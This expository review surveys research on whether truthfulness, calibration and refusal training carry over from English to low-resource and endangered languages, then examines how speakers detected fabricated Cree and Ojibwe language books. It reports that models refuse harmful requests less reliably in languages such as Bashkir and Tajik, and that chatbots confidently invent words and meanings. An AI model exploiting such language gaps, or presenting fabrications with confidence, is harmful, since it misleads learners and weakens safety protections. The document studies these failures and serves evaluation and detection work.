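Training for truthfulness and safety carries over only partly, and how far depends on the model, the language and the ability. In Basque, post-training improved some models' truthfulness about as much as it did in English, but hardly changed that of others. In African languages, a model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain. Training in English has greatly reduced toxic text in other major languages, but models decline harmful requests less reliably in some languages with little text. None of these tests covers a language spoken only by the grandparent generation.

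The three abilities need separate tests because a model can have one without the others. In a given language, it may answer few factual questions correctly but indicate when it can't answer, or it may answer well but help with a request that it would decline in English.

### Shared representations and weak comprehension

Most post-training material is in English. *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that over two-thirds of instruction data for fine-tuning is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Good behaviour in most languages therefore has to come largely from training in other languages.

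Training can carry over between languages because a model processes different languages partly in the same way. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then changes these numbers in a series of stages called layers. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes early layers that represent each language differently, middle layers where these representations become more similar, and final layers where they separate again. If post-training changes how the middle layers process an insult, the change should carry over to every language in which insults reach those layers in a similar form.

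To test how much the languages share, Xiao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish questions with true premises from questions with false ones, using the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, because OpenAI released it. At the layer where transfer worked best, a classifier trained on English was right 89 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent in Khmer, so much of the signal, but not all of it, was common to both languages.

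The main reason to expect poor transfer is that a model may not correctly interpret requests in a language it has seen very little of. A threat or a false premise may then never produce the internal pattern that English training taught the model to act on. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the model's internal patterns for harm in English, whether they were literal translations or versions adapted to the local culture. The evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

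Facts may also transfer poorly. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that models mostly process information in the language of the prompt, which limits their access to facts learned in another language. This seems to conflict with the shared middle layers that Xiao and colleagues describe. Both findings could be right if recognising a suspicious question takes less language-specific knowledge than recalling a fact, but neither study tests this.

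### True answers in Basque and English

TruthfulQA consists of 817 English questions about things people often get wrong, such as what happens if you cut an earthworm in half. A model does well if it avoids repeating the popular mistake. For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate the questions into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They tested the base and post-trained versions of six open models from 2024. Another model, trained for the purpose, judged whether each answer was truthful.

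The table gives the percentage of truthful answers before and after post-training.

| Model | English, before | English, after | English, gain | Basque, before | Basque, after | Basque, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.7 | 84.0 | 28.3 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.0 | 82.9 | 36.9 | 40.4 | 68.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.2 | 75.9 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 | 79.1 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
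| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 66.2 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 47.4 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 71.0 | 30.1 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 2.0 |

On average, post-training added 30 points in English and 13 in Basque, but the average describes none of the models well. The two Gemma models gained roughly as much in Basque as in English, while three of the four Llama models gained less than four points in Basque. A large improvement in English therefore doesn't guarantee one in Basque. The scores don't explain why the models differ, but Gemma may have understood Basque better to begin with, or its developers may have used more languages in post-training.

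The model that judged the answers agreed with human markers less often in Basque than in English, so the Basque scores are less certain. But human markers also found no improvement in Basque when they read 100 answers from each version of Llama 3 70B. The share of truthful answers rose from 36 to 67 per cent in English and fell from 54 to 48 per cent in Basque, though the fall could be due to chance.

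The table leaves out Spanish, Catalan and Galician because their base scores are misleading. The test counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, and the base models often gave similar answers in these languages but rarely in English or Basque. A low score in Basque usually meant that a base model had repeated a misconception. For example, all the base models answered in Basque that cutting an earthworm in half makes two new earthworms.

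Even a model that does well in both languages can express uncertainty in one and not in the other. When the researchers asked who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life", Gemma 2 27B replied in English that people often attribute the line to Virginia Woolf but that there is no definitive proof. In Spanish it simply named Woolf. In Basque, without expressing any doubt, it falsely attributed the line to the psychologist Abraham Maslow and added that it was part of his theory of human needs.

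The questions also cover little of Basque life. Most depend on a place or a date, and many concern the United States, including one about what it is illegal to do to a flag there. The Basque version measures whether a model repeats familiar, often American misconceptions in Basque, but not whether it would invent a Basque custom or ancestor.

### True answers in African languages

Bayes and colleagues had professional translators put TruthfulQA into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. In this version, models chose from listed answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by four leading models of the time.

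| Model | English | Average of six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 57.7 |
| o1-preview | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 81.9 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 58.1 |

All four models scored within four points of each other in English but differed by up to 24 points in the African languages. Someone choosing a model for Hausa or Zulu by its English score would have picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored well below o1-preview in those languages. OpenAI funded the work and employed some of the researchers, a possible source of bias since its o1-preview came first, although its GPT-4 came last.

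The study did not test base versions of these models, so it shows that truthfulness differs between languages but not how much post-training carried over. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap, as o1-preview did compared with GPT-4. Multiple-choice questions also hide whether a model would invent an answer, as they did in the Igbo test.

### Measuring whether confidence is right

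To abstain at the right times, a model needs a measure of confidence that works in the language of the question. One measure is the probability the model assigns to its answer, and another is the confidence it outputs in words or as a percentage.

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90 per cent confident in 60 answers, of which 45 (75 per cent) are right, so the gap is 15 points. It is 50 per cent confident in the other 40, of which 16 (40 per cent) are right, a gap of 10 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

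A model with low calibration error may still be bad at choosing when to abstain. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives the example of a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent confidence in every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to trust one answer more than another. Grimbly therefore also measures ranking, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

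### What remains at equal accuracy

Grimbly's November 2026 study compares English with 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 school and university questions that translators put into each language. The main results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B. The study used the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence and scored how well this ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The score was 0.82 in English, which is fairly good, and 0.60 in the African languages, which is only slightly better than chance.

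This gap may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the language. The models were only half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and confidence may work badly on hard questions in any language. Grimbly therefore removed the easier English questions until accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages. The gap almost disappeared, because confidence in English also ranks answers poorly on hard questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the score was 0.54, lower than the average for the African languages. When Grimbly also restricted the African languages to the same hard questions, English kept a small lead of about 0.05.

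Little or no gap remains when accuracy is held equal, but this comparison matches all the African-language questions with only the hardest English ones. Grimbly also compared questions of equal difficulty, judging difficulty by other models' errors in English. Between 54 and 91 per cent of the original gap remained, depending on the method, but the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. A question that is easy in English may be hard in Ewe for a model that reads Ewe poorly, so the study can't separate the effects of weak confidence and weak comprehension.

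Grimbly calculated what share of questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its overall error rate in English. In the African languages, it could answer only 7.6 per cent. If its confidence had ranked all its correct answers above its incorrect ones, it could have answered about 51 per cent. Low accuracy and poor ranking therefore each explain about half of the shortfall.

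Grimbly used a standard formula to adjust each model's confidence in each language, which cut the calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the share of questions that the models could safely answer stayed at about 7.5 per cent, because the formula lowered the confidence figures without changing their order. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a model as well calibrated even if its confidence figures didn't help speakers decide which answers to trust.

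Larger models did not close the gap either. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55 to 82 per cent in English but only from 30 to 39 per cent in the African languages. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap in ranking at equal difficulty.

### Confidence can transfer without knowledge

Post-training may contribute to overconfidence in small languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to follow instructions, using datasets in high-resource languages, then tested them on the same multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the training data, the models became more confident but no more accurate, which makes their wrong answers more convincing to speakers.

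The size of the effect depended on the model and the training data. With one dataset, Gemma 2 2B's average calibration error over the 42 languages rose from 0.051 to 0.317, while its accuracy rose only from 32.6 to 37.2 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's error rose from 0.023 to 0.071.

Label smoothing, a change to the training, reduced the problem. Ordinary training pushes a model to give all of the probability to the next token in the example. Label smoothing sets that target slightly lower and spreads the remainder over the other tokens, which discourages extreme confidence. With this change, Gemma's error was 0.044 and its accuracy hardly changed. The method needs no text in the smaller languages, so it could in principle help where no such text exists. But it mainly improves calibration, so it may not help a model choose which questions to answer.

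A model's stated confidence can behave differently from its internal probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that, in seven large languages, post-training worsened the calibration of internal probabilities but improved that of stated confidence. Calibration was best in English. In Grimbly's African tests, however, stated confidence was less reliable, with a calibration error of 0.56 against 0.43 for internal probabilities on the same questions. Asking a chatbot how sure it is may therefore be especially unhelpful in a language it knows poorly.

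Readers can also misjudge how much doubt a model's wording expresses. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten speakers of each language how confident a model seemed when it used various expressions. Japanese speakers rated expressions of high certainty lower than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers rated expressions of low certainty higher than most. A literal translation of "probably" may therefore suggest more or less doubt than the model's developers intended. Nobody appears to have measured this for an endangered language.

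### Correct answers that a model withholds

A system that is overconfident on average can still be underconfident in some correct answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial systems, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, on 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. The systems had to choose what the user wanted from a list of 59 options. A system would act on a request if its confidence was at least 90 per cent, and would otherwise pass it to a person.

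In one example, gpt-6-luna correctly interpreted a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98, 52 and 30 per cent respectively. Only the English version would have passed the threshold for an automatic answer. Across all requests that the systems interpreted correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often, depending on the system. For requests that speakers had originally written in 16 African languages, the gap between the originals and their English translations was 25 to 33 points.

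These results show that the problem persists in current systems. It affects usefulness more than truthfulness, since requests that passed the threshold rarely received wrong answers in any language. Translating the requests into English first shrank the gap in the 51-language test to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but this requires a good translation program, which few endangered languages have.

A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by answering a question it should reject. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B had internal signals that helped separate true from false premises, but its answers often did not reflect them. It identified 30.6 per cent of false premises in English, 8.2 per cent in Khmer and 0.7 per cent in Lao. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B identified 58.5, 33.3 and 31.3 per cent respectively.

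A hint that the premise might be false raised the smaller model's score in Vietnamese from 19.7 to 44.2 per cent, which suggests that the model could already do better. In Lao, the hint raised the score only to 2.0 per cent. Such hints may help little when a model barely understands the language.

### Adapting a model to one language

Developers sometimes adapt a general model to a language by training it further on text in that language, which can change how readily the model abstains. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested two adapted Llama models, Llama-Krikri-8B for Greek and French-Alpaca for French. The test contained 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting information.

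When the instructions allowed the models to say that a problem had no solution, each adapted model abstained more often in the language it was adapted to than in English. It correctly rejected more unsolvable problems but also wrongly rejected more solvable ones, an error that a test with only unsolvable problems would have missed. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that adaptation seems to lower the threshold for abstaining in the new language.

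The adapted models had not become better at mathematics. Under ordinary instructions, Krikri solved 14.7 per cent of the solvable problems in Greek, and the general Llama 3.1 8B solved 14.4 per cent. Greek and French have plenty of text, and an unsolvable equation is quite different from an unknown ancestor. Still, anyone who adapts a model to an endangered language should check both kinds of abstention.

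### Using several languages to decide when to abstain

Several methods use a model's knowledge of other languages to decide whether it should answer. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), a model answers a question, comments on its own answer in three related languages, and uses these comments to decide whether to keep the answer. The reasoning is that a gap in the model's knowledge in one language may be easier to notice from another.

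The comments can be wrong too. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates several comments in each language and measures how much they change the decision compared with having no comments. It ignores the comments if their effect is small and otherwise takes a majority vote. A decision counted as correct if it kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. With GPT-4o, the share of correct decisions rose from 72.5 per cent with the earlier method to 73.8 per cent on one set of questions, and from 73.0 to 75.4 per cent on another. The gains are small, and the languages tested, including Bengali, Telugu and Nepali, all have millions of speakers.

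Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, reports larger gains from comparing a model's answers across languages. A program translates the question into six other languages, the model answers in each, and the program translates the answers back. The model abstains if they differ too much. The best score of any model rose by 71.2 per cent in Bengali, 20.1 per cent in Swahili and 15.5 per cent in English, but fell by 24.6 per cent in Yoruba. Duwal suggests that poor translation may explain the drop in Yoruba.

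These percentages are relative (in Bengali, the score rose from 0.245 to 0.42) and come from only 200 questions per language. The scoring also favours the new method, because it gives credit for correct abstentions and the models without the method never abstained. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 20 right, for a score of 0.20. If it instead abstained on half the questions at random, it would give about 10 right answers and withhold about 40 wrong ones. Duwal's formula counts both as correct, then multiplies their share of all questions (0.50) by the share answered (0.50), for a score of 0.25. Part of the improvement could therefore come without better judgement, though random abstention would not explain all of the gain in Bengali.

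Agreement is also weaker evidence when the knowledge belongs to one small community. If a model has never seen a family's genealogy, asking about it in Spanish, Hindi and Greek will not supply the missing names. If the answers disagree, the model abstains, as intended. But they may also agree on a name that is common in the region.

### Toxic text and harmful requests

Training has carried over between languages most clearly in reducing toxic text, such as insults and threats. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models on 24,576 pairs of English texts, one toxic and one not, to make the non-toxic text in each pair more probable. They had the models continue each prompt 25 times, using prompts in 17 languages, and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. Training reduced this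 share from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2 to 20.1 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside mGPT. They found units that responded to toxic prompts in several languages and made toxic words in several languages more likely. Training in English made these units less active, so the effect spread to the other languages. This is direct evidence for the argument from shared representations.

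Hindi, Korean and Czech improved least in mGPT, possibly because its representations of them matched English less closely. The researchers measured this match by testing how well a model could pair sentences with their translations, and closer matches predicted better transfer of the training. A similar test on an endangered language might warn early of poor transfer, if speakers could supply enough translated sentences. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent and often less varied.

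Low toxicity is only one part of safety. A model could describe an invented funeral rite in polite language and still pass a toxicity test. The tests also favour larger languages, because the researchers could use only those that their automatic toxicity scorer supported.

Declining a harmful request is harder than avoiding certain words, because the model has to recognise what the user wants. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct declined harmful requests far less reliably in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, with Belarusian in between. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns in an industry brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in languages with fewer resources.

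It is difficult to measure whether this training carries over. The brief describes tests by several governments in which automatic judges and human experts disagreed substantially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has a great deal of text, so the problem isn't limited to languages with little text. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) adds that tests of free text can fail to distinguish unsafe behaviour from an inability to write the language. For example, a garbled reply to a harmful request is not a proper refusal, but it may not help anyone do harm.

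### Caution about cultural protocol

None of these studies tests whether a model's caution about cultural protocol carries over between languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* comes closest because it adapted some of its prompts to local culture, but those prompts concerned harm in general and not a community's rules about its own knowledge. The Australian classroom test showed that chatbots could breach protocol even while explaining it, so models may have little reliable caution to carry over.

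Transfer may be weaker for cultural protocols than for toxic text, because insults have much in common across languages, whereas a protocol may belong to one community. Suppose a community allows people to tell a certain story only in winter. A model trained in English to be careful with Indigenous knowledge might add a general warning in any language it understands. But it could follow the winter rule only if it had learned that rule, and the community may never have written it down.

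Equal caution in both languages might not be right. A person who writes in the community's language may be entitled to hear a story that an outsider is not, but a chatbot usually can't tell who is asking or what the community allows that person to know. A fair test would therefore need custodians to judge the replies. It would also need to include stories that anyone may hear, so that a model could not pass by refusing everything. Publishing the test questions might reveal restricted knowledge.

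### How far the results reach

The languages in these studies are in a much stronger position than most endangered languages. Bashkir has about 1.1 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5.1 million, and UNESCO lists both as vulnerable, a milder category than definitively endangered. Welsh, a minority language with institutional support, had the lowest share of automatically handled requests among all 51 languages on one of the three systems Yao and colleagues tested.

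The number of speakers is a poor predictor of how a model will behave. Northern Sotho has the fewest speakers of the six African languages in the truthfulness test, about 4.6 million, yet o1-preview scored higher in it (73.4 per cent) than in Yoruba (65.3 per cent), which has about 40 million. How well the model understands the language seems to matter more. Models have seen very little of most endangered languages, so training in English will probably transfer less well to those languages than to Basque or Yoruba. This is an inference from larger languages, and a particular model could be an exception, as Gemma was in Basque.

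In Grimbly's results, when a model's accuracy was close to guessing, its confidence was close to useless, both in English and in the African languages. This suggests that a model may be able to safely answer almost no questions in a language it can barely read, even if it has learned to abstain in English.

Extending the tests to larger languages would be fairly easy. Calvo Figueras and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate TruthfulQA, and models scored almost the same on this translation as on a professional one. They warn that good machine translation may not exist for every language. In an endangered language, the translated questions could contain invented words, and a model might then give a wrong answer to a question that no speaker would understand.

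## How do speakers and communities detect fabrications?

Speakers have usually detected fabrications by reading a text and noticing words that were wrong or that they had never heard. Dictionaries and programs can help, but a program that checks only the form of words will accept a real word with a false meaning. A series of language books on Amazon, apparently from 2024 or earlier, contained many such words.

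### Language books by untraceable authors

Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation, an organisation of First Nations in Ontario. She collects books in Anishinaabemowin, which includes Ojibwe, and ordered *The Most Frequently Used Ojibwe Verbs* by "Noah Whitecloud" from Amazon. Becking reports in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* that McLeod-Shabogesic liked the layout but found the book "riddled with inaccurate translations". She asked friends who knew the language whether they had seen it. Her son, who teaches Anishinaabemowin, had already come across it.

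Similar books existed for Plains Cree, Blackfoot, Inuktitut and Yurok, and the supposed author's name and home community changed with the language. According to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, the books had nearly identical covers and cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars.

APTN, a Canadian Indigenous broadcaster, showed sample text from *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, by "Thomas Bear", to Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation. He suspected a problem within seconds. The book translated *nikan* as "all", but Lewis said it means "in the front". He did not recognise *kostaw*. The book also used capital letters, which standard Cree spelling does not use. Even the subject was odd, because adjectives, according to Lewis, don't fully exist in Cree, a language built around verbs.

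Other clues required no knowledge of Cree. APTN searched for the book's ISBN and found nothing. It also found no trace of a Cree teacher called Thomas Bear, and Lewis had never heard of him, although Plains Cree instructors generally know one another. All three customer reviews called the book a scam.

APTN also ran the book's introduction through three AI detectors, which all rated it 100 per cent AI-generated. This is weaker evidence, because detectors make mistakes and the introduction and word list may have different origins. The other signs are common among suspect books. Indicator's *Amazon is selling hundreds of seemingly AI-generated biographies for children* describes 517 children's books, many by prolific but mysterious authors with synthetic profile pictures.

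Amazon removed the Cree adjectives book and several other titles after APTN contacted the company, but a handful of similar books stayed on sale. The Ojibwe series was listed as "currently unavailable" after an outcry on social media, then reappeared under new listings. Amazon would not confirm who was selling the Cree book. It told APTN that it removes books that break its guidelines and suspends publishers' accounts to prevent repeated abuse. The guidelines allow AI-generated books but require authors to disclose them.

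Amazon also says it limits each author to ten new titles a week. The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?* describes an author with no online presence who exceeded that limit without attracting Amazon's attention. Stricter enforcement might not have stopped the language books, because they appeared under several authors' names.

### Fifteen Cree entries

Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, wanted to show systematically that the books were fraudulent so that Amazon would remove them. In *AI*, an unfinished technical report, he went through the first eight verbs and seven nouns in the Plains Cree lists and judged five of the verbs and three of the nouns entirely wrong. The report is undated, but an Amazon link in it has a timestamp from October 2024.

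| Entry | Meaning in the book | Arppe's correction |
|---|---|---|
| *miyo* | do | "good" or "well", an element that goes before a verb |
| *itêw* | be | "he or she speaks to someone" |
| *kiteyimiht* | know | perhaps a corruption of *kiskêyihtam*, "he or she knows something" |
| *mîcisow* | get | "he or she has a meal" |
| *niteh* | want | "my heart" |
| *amisk* | time | "beaver" |
| *êkwa* | thing | "and" |
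| *mêstakâs* | sir | a misspelling of *mêscakâs*, a diminutive of "strand of hair" |

The other seven entries were at least partly right. The book correctly translated *nâpêw* as "man" and *pimâtisiwin* as "life". It mistranslated *pimpahtâ*, which means "run", as "come", another verb of motion.

A wrong meaning can be hard to spot when the word itself is real. *Amisk*, for example, is a correctly spelt Cree noun, so readers can't detect the error from its form. They have to know the word already or look it up.

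Someone who knows the grammar can spot a wrong ending from the word alone. The book's example sentence for *mîcisow* begins with *nimîcisow*, supposedly meaning "I get". The prefix *ni-* means "I", but the ending *-w* is for "he or she". The correct form, *nimîcison*, means "I have a meal", so the book's translation is also wrong.

*Kiteyimiht* appears not to be a real Cree word. A speaker would not recognise it, a dictionary would not list it, and a program would find no known stem in it. A rare or dialectal word could also fail all three tests, so none of them is conclusive alone. The case against *kiteyimiht* is stronger because Cree has an ordinary word for "know" that looks rather like it.

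Six of the eight wrong entries are real Cree words, or parts of words, given false meanings. A spellchecker would probably miss most of the errors, flagging only *kiteyimiht* and *mêstakâs*, and perhaps *niteh* for its missing vowel mark.

Even a sample as small as 15 entries can be enough to reject a whole book. If only a tenth of a book's entries were wrong, 15 random entries would include eight or more wrong ones about once in 30,000 tries. Arppe took his 15 from the start of the lists, not at random, but he saw the same patterns when he glanced at other pages.

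### Did a chatbot write the books?

Arppe first feared that someone had copied and recombined his laboratory's Cree dictionary and texts. After deciding that this had not happened directly, he asked the free version of ChatGPT, which he identifies as 4o mini, for the ten most common Cree verbs with example sentences. The answer resembled the books. Most of it was gibberish that looked like Cree, with an occasional correct meaning. When he asked for the ten most common Cree adjectives, ChatGPT listed ten without mentioning that the category hardly fits the language.

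The book contains the same kind of error as ChatGPT's lists, but the entries differ. Of the book's first eight verbs, only *mîcisow* is among the verbs ChatGPT listed, and ChatGPT translated it almost correctly as "to eat". ChatGPT also gave only ten nouns when Arppe asked for a thousand, so one simple request would not have produced a book. Whoever made the books may have used another model or sent many requests.

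He inferred from similar output that a chatbot wrote them. That is reasonable, especially given the invented authors, but neither Arppe nor APTN traced the text to a particular model. The entries would mislead a learner just as badly if a person had made them up.

### What each method can catch

The table shows how four ways of checking would be expected to handle three of the book's errors, based on how each method works rather than on a test.

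| Method | *amisk* as "time" | *nimîcisow* for "I get" | *kiteyimiht* as "know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Caught, since the entry gives "beaver" | Uncertain, since dictionaries list few inflected forms | Suspicious, since there is no entry |
| Morphological analyser | Missed, since the form is valid | Caught, since prefix and ending do not match | Suspicious, since there is no known stem |
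| Corpus search | Caught if the reader understands the examples | Suspicious if absent | Suspicious if absent |
| Fluent reader | Caught | Caught | Unrecognised |

Automated hallucination detectors are not in the table because developers have mostly trained them on false statements, not on invented words.

### Dictionaries

A dictionary is the simplest way to catch a false meaning, but a word's absence from one is poor evidence that the word doesn't exist. In *Expanding the coverage of a computational model for an endangered language*, Arppe, Schmirler and colleagues put the typical dictionary of an endangered language at 5,000 to 20,000 entries. The Oxford English Dictionary has more than 600,000. Plains Cree is unusually fortunate to have four modern dictionaries, and even these overlap only partly.

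Researchers used a program to match the entries in two Cree dictionaries to those in a third, Arok Wolvengrey's dictionary of 16,453 entries, allowing for inflected forms. They could not match 31.6 per cent of the 8,986 entries in the Maskwacîs Cree Dictionary or 67.5 per cent of the 23,117 entries in the Alberta Elders' Cree Dictionary. Spelling and regional vocabulary explained some of the mismatches, but many of the missing words belong to the core vocabulary of Plains Cree. Treating absence from Wolvengrey's dictionary as proof of fabrication would have meant rejecting about two-thirds of the elders' entries.

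Inflected forms cause another difficulty. A beginner who wants to check *nimîcison* has to know that the dictionary lists it under *mîcisow*.

### Morphological analysers

A morphological analyser can make that connection. It is a rule-based program that checks whether a word form can be built from known stems and endings. The Plains Cree analyser contains about 16,500 stems, according to GiellaLT's *Plains Cree documentation*, and powers a spellchecker, an electronic dictionary and a language-learning program.

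Analysers also fail to recognise many genuine words. *The Morphological Core of Dungan* (Alekseev and Nikolenko, 2026) describes an analyser for Dungan, a relative of Mandarin spoken in Central Asia. It recognised about 73 per cent of the words in the texts used to develop it, mostly Wikipedia articles, and 80 to 85 per cent in held-out texts. Used to detect fabrications, it would have flagged 15 to 27 per cent of the words in texts that chatbots did not write.

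Better grammar rules would remove few of these false alarms. Depending on the type of text, 78 to 95 per cent of the failures were words missing from the analyser's lexicon. At most 4.5 per cent came from grammar that Alekseev and Nikolenko had deliberately left out. Even a list of stems with no grammar recognised 67.4 per cent of the words.

Alekseev and Nikolenko made separate versions for the two main Dungan dialects. On the same texts, the versions differed by only 1.2 percentage points, almost entirely because one lacked a word for "to be" or "become" that occurred 147 times.

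Filling every such gap may be impossible. CKMorph, an analyser for Central Kurdish, failed to find the right analysis for 4.1 per cent of the valid words it was tested on. *CKMorph* (2021) attributes some of these failures to missing dialect forms and calls complete coverage of local variation impractical.

An analyser can also accept an invented word if it allows stems to combine freely. For "benchmarks", ChatGPT 4.0 wrote the Irish compound *bhinncheisteanna*, from *binn* ("peak") and *ceisteanna* ("questions"). Castilho and colleagues found that ChatGPT had correctly softened the consonant in the middle. An analyser that contains both nouns and the rule for joining them would have no basis for rejecting the word.

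Banning unlisted combinations would catch such words, but it would be a poor rule for Plains Cree because speakers still form new words by combining the language's own parts. Most of the vocabulary is built this way. For example, *-âpisk-* ("metal") occurs in both *pîwapisk* ("piece of metal") and *kipâpiskaham* ("he closes it with metal, locks it"). Wolvengrey's database divides about 10,400 verbs into 1,784 opening elements, 308 middle ones and 457 final ones. The opening and final elements alone could form over 800,000 pairs.

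Arppe and colleagues have built a model that ranks possible combinations by likelihood, which could help an analyser recognise genuine words that no dictionary lists. However, the analyser would also accept well-formed fabrications, because a high rank means only that a word resembles known Cree words.

### Corpus search

*A Morphosyntactically Tagged Corpus for Plains Cree* (Arppe, Schmirler and colleagues, 2019) describes a corpus, or searchable collection of texts, based on stories, speeches and conversations that Freda Ahenakew and H. C. Wolfart collected and edited from the 1970s to the 1990s. Users can search by word, ending or grammatical feature, and the search page shows each match in its sentence. Someone who doubted that *êkwa* meant "thing" could look up how speakers had used it.

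A word's absence from the corpus proves little, because the corpus has only about 80,000 words of running Cree text. A word that occurs on average once in 100,000 words, with its occurrences spread at random, has a 45 per cent chance of being missing from a corpus this size.

*From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual* (2024) treats any word missing from a large reference list as non-existent. The Ukrainian list has 2.6 million distinct words, and the Arabic list, which combines historical, modern and dialect collections, has 3.9 million. The Plains Cree corpus has only 16,532 distinct word forms, less than a hundredth of the Ukrainian total, so the same rule would classify many real Cree words as non-existent.

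### Why most alarms can be false

In a hypothetical text of 1,000 words, 50 are fabricated. A checker flags 45 of them, along with 95 valid words from a dialect that its dictionary does not cover. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32 per cent, are correct.

The checker catches 90 per cent of the fabricated words and accepts 90 per cent of the valid ones, but most of its flags are wrong because the text has 19 times as many valid words as fabricated ones. In a 1,000-word text where half the words were fabricated, it would flag 450 fabricated words and 50 valid ones, so 90 per cent of its flags would be right. The same program could therefore expose a fraudulent book but cast doubt on valid words in a sound textbook.

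Only five of the 860 words that the checker does not flag are fabricated. A community could reasonably skip those 860 and ask speakers about the 140 flagged words. If it then added the confirmed dialect words to the dictionary, the checker would raise fewer false alarms on the next text.

Measured error rates vary widely. *Grammatical Error Correction for Low-Resource Languages* (2024) tested a rule-based spellchecker for Zarma, a West African language, on 3,539 sentences with planted typing errors. The spellchecker caught every error and wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of the correct words. Language models caught fewer errors and raised more false alarms. At the spellchecker's rates, about 68 per cent of the flags in the invented example would be right. Only about 15 per cent would be right if the checker caught 45 of the 50 fabrications and flagged 27 per cent of valid words, the share the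 Dungan analyser would have flagged in its development texts.

Planted typing errors are also easier to catch than false meanings. A check of form would catch about a quarter of the wrong entries in the Cree lists. If the 50 fabrications resembled those entries, the checker would find only 12 or 13 of them. With 95 false alarms, about 12 per cent of its flags would be correct.

### Back-translation and repeated questions

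Arppe informally tried back-translation on a Sanskrit book that seemed to belong to the same series, and Google Translate gave the expected meaning for some of the words. He drew no conclusion about the rest. Even a match is weak evidence, as GPT-3's back-translations showed, and few endangered languages have a translation program.

Asking a chatbot the same question more than once is another check that needs no speaker. In Arppe's queries, ChatGPT gave *pākwāhk* as "to run" in one list of verbs and "to play" in the next. It gave *kīhkīw* as "to sing" and later as "big". These contradictions show that at least some of the answers were unreliable. Consistent answers are only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat the same error every time.

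### Reading by fluent speakers

A fluent reader can notice faults that a word-by-word check would miss. The book's first example sentence, *Niya aya nâpêw*, is supposed to mean "I have a man". *Niya* ("I") and *nâpêw* ("man") are real words, but Cree marks the person on the verb, so the sentence should use *nitayâwâw*. Lewis could also judge whether a book of Cree adjectives made sense at all, which a dictionary search would not test.

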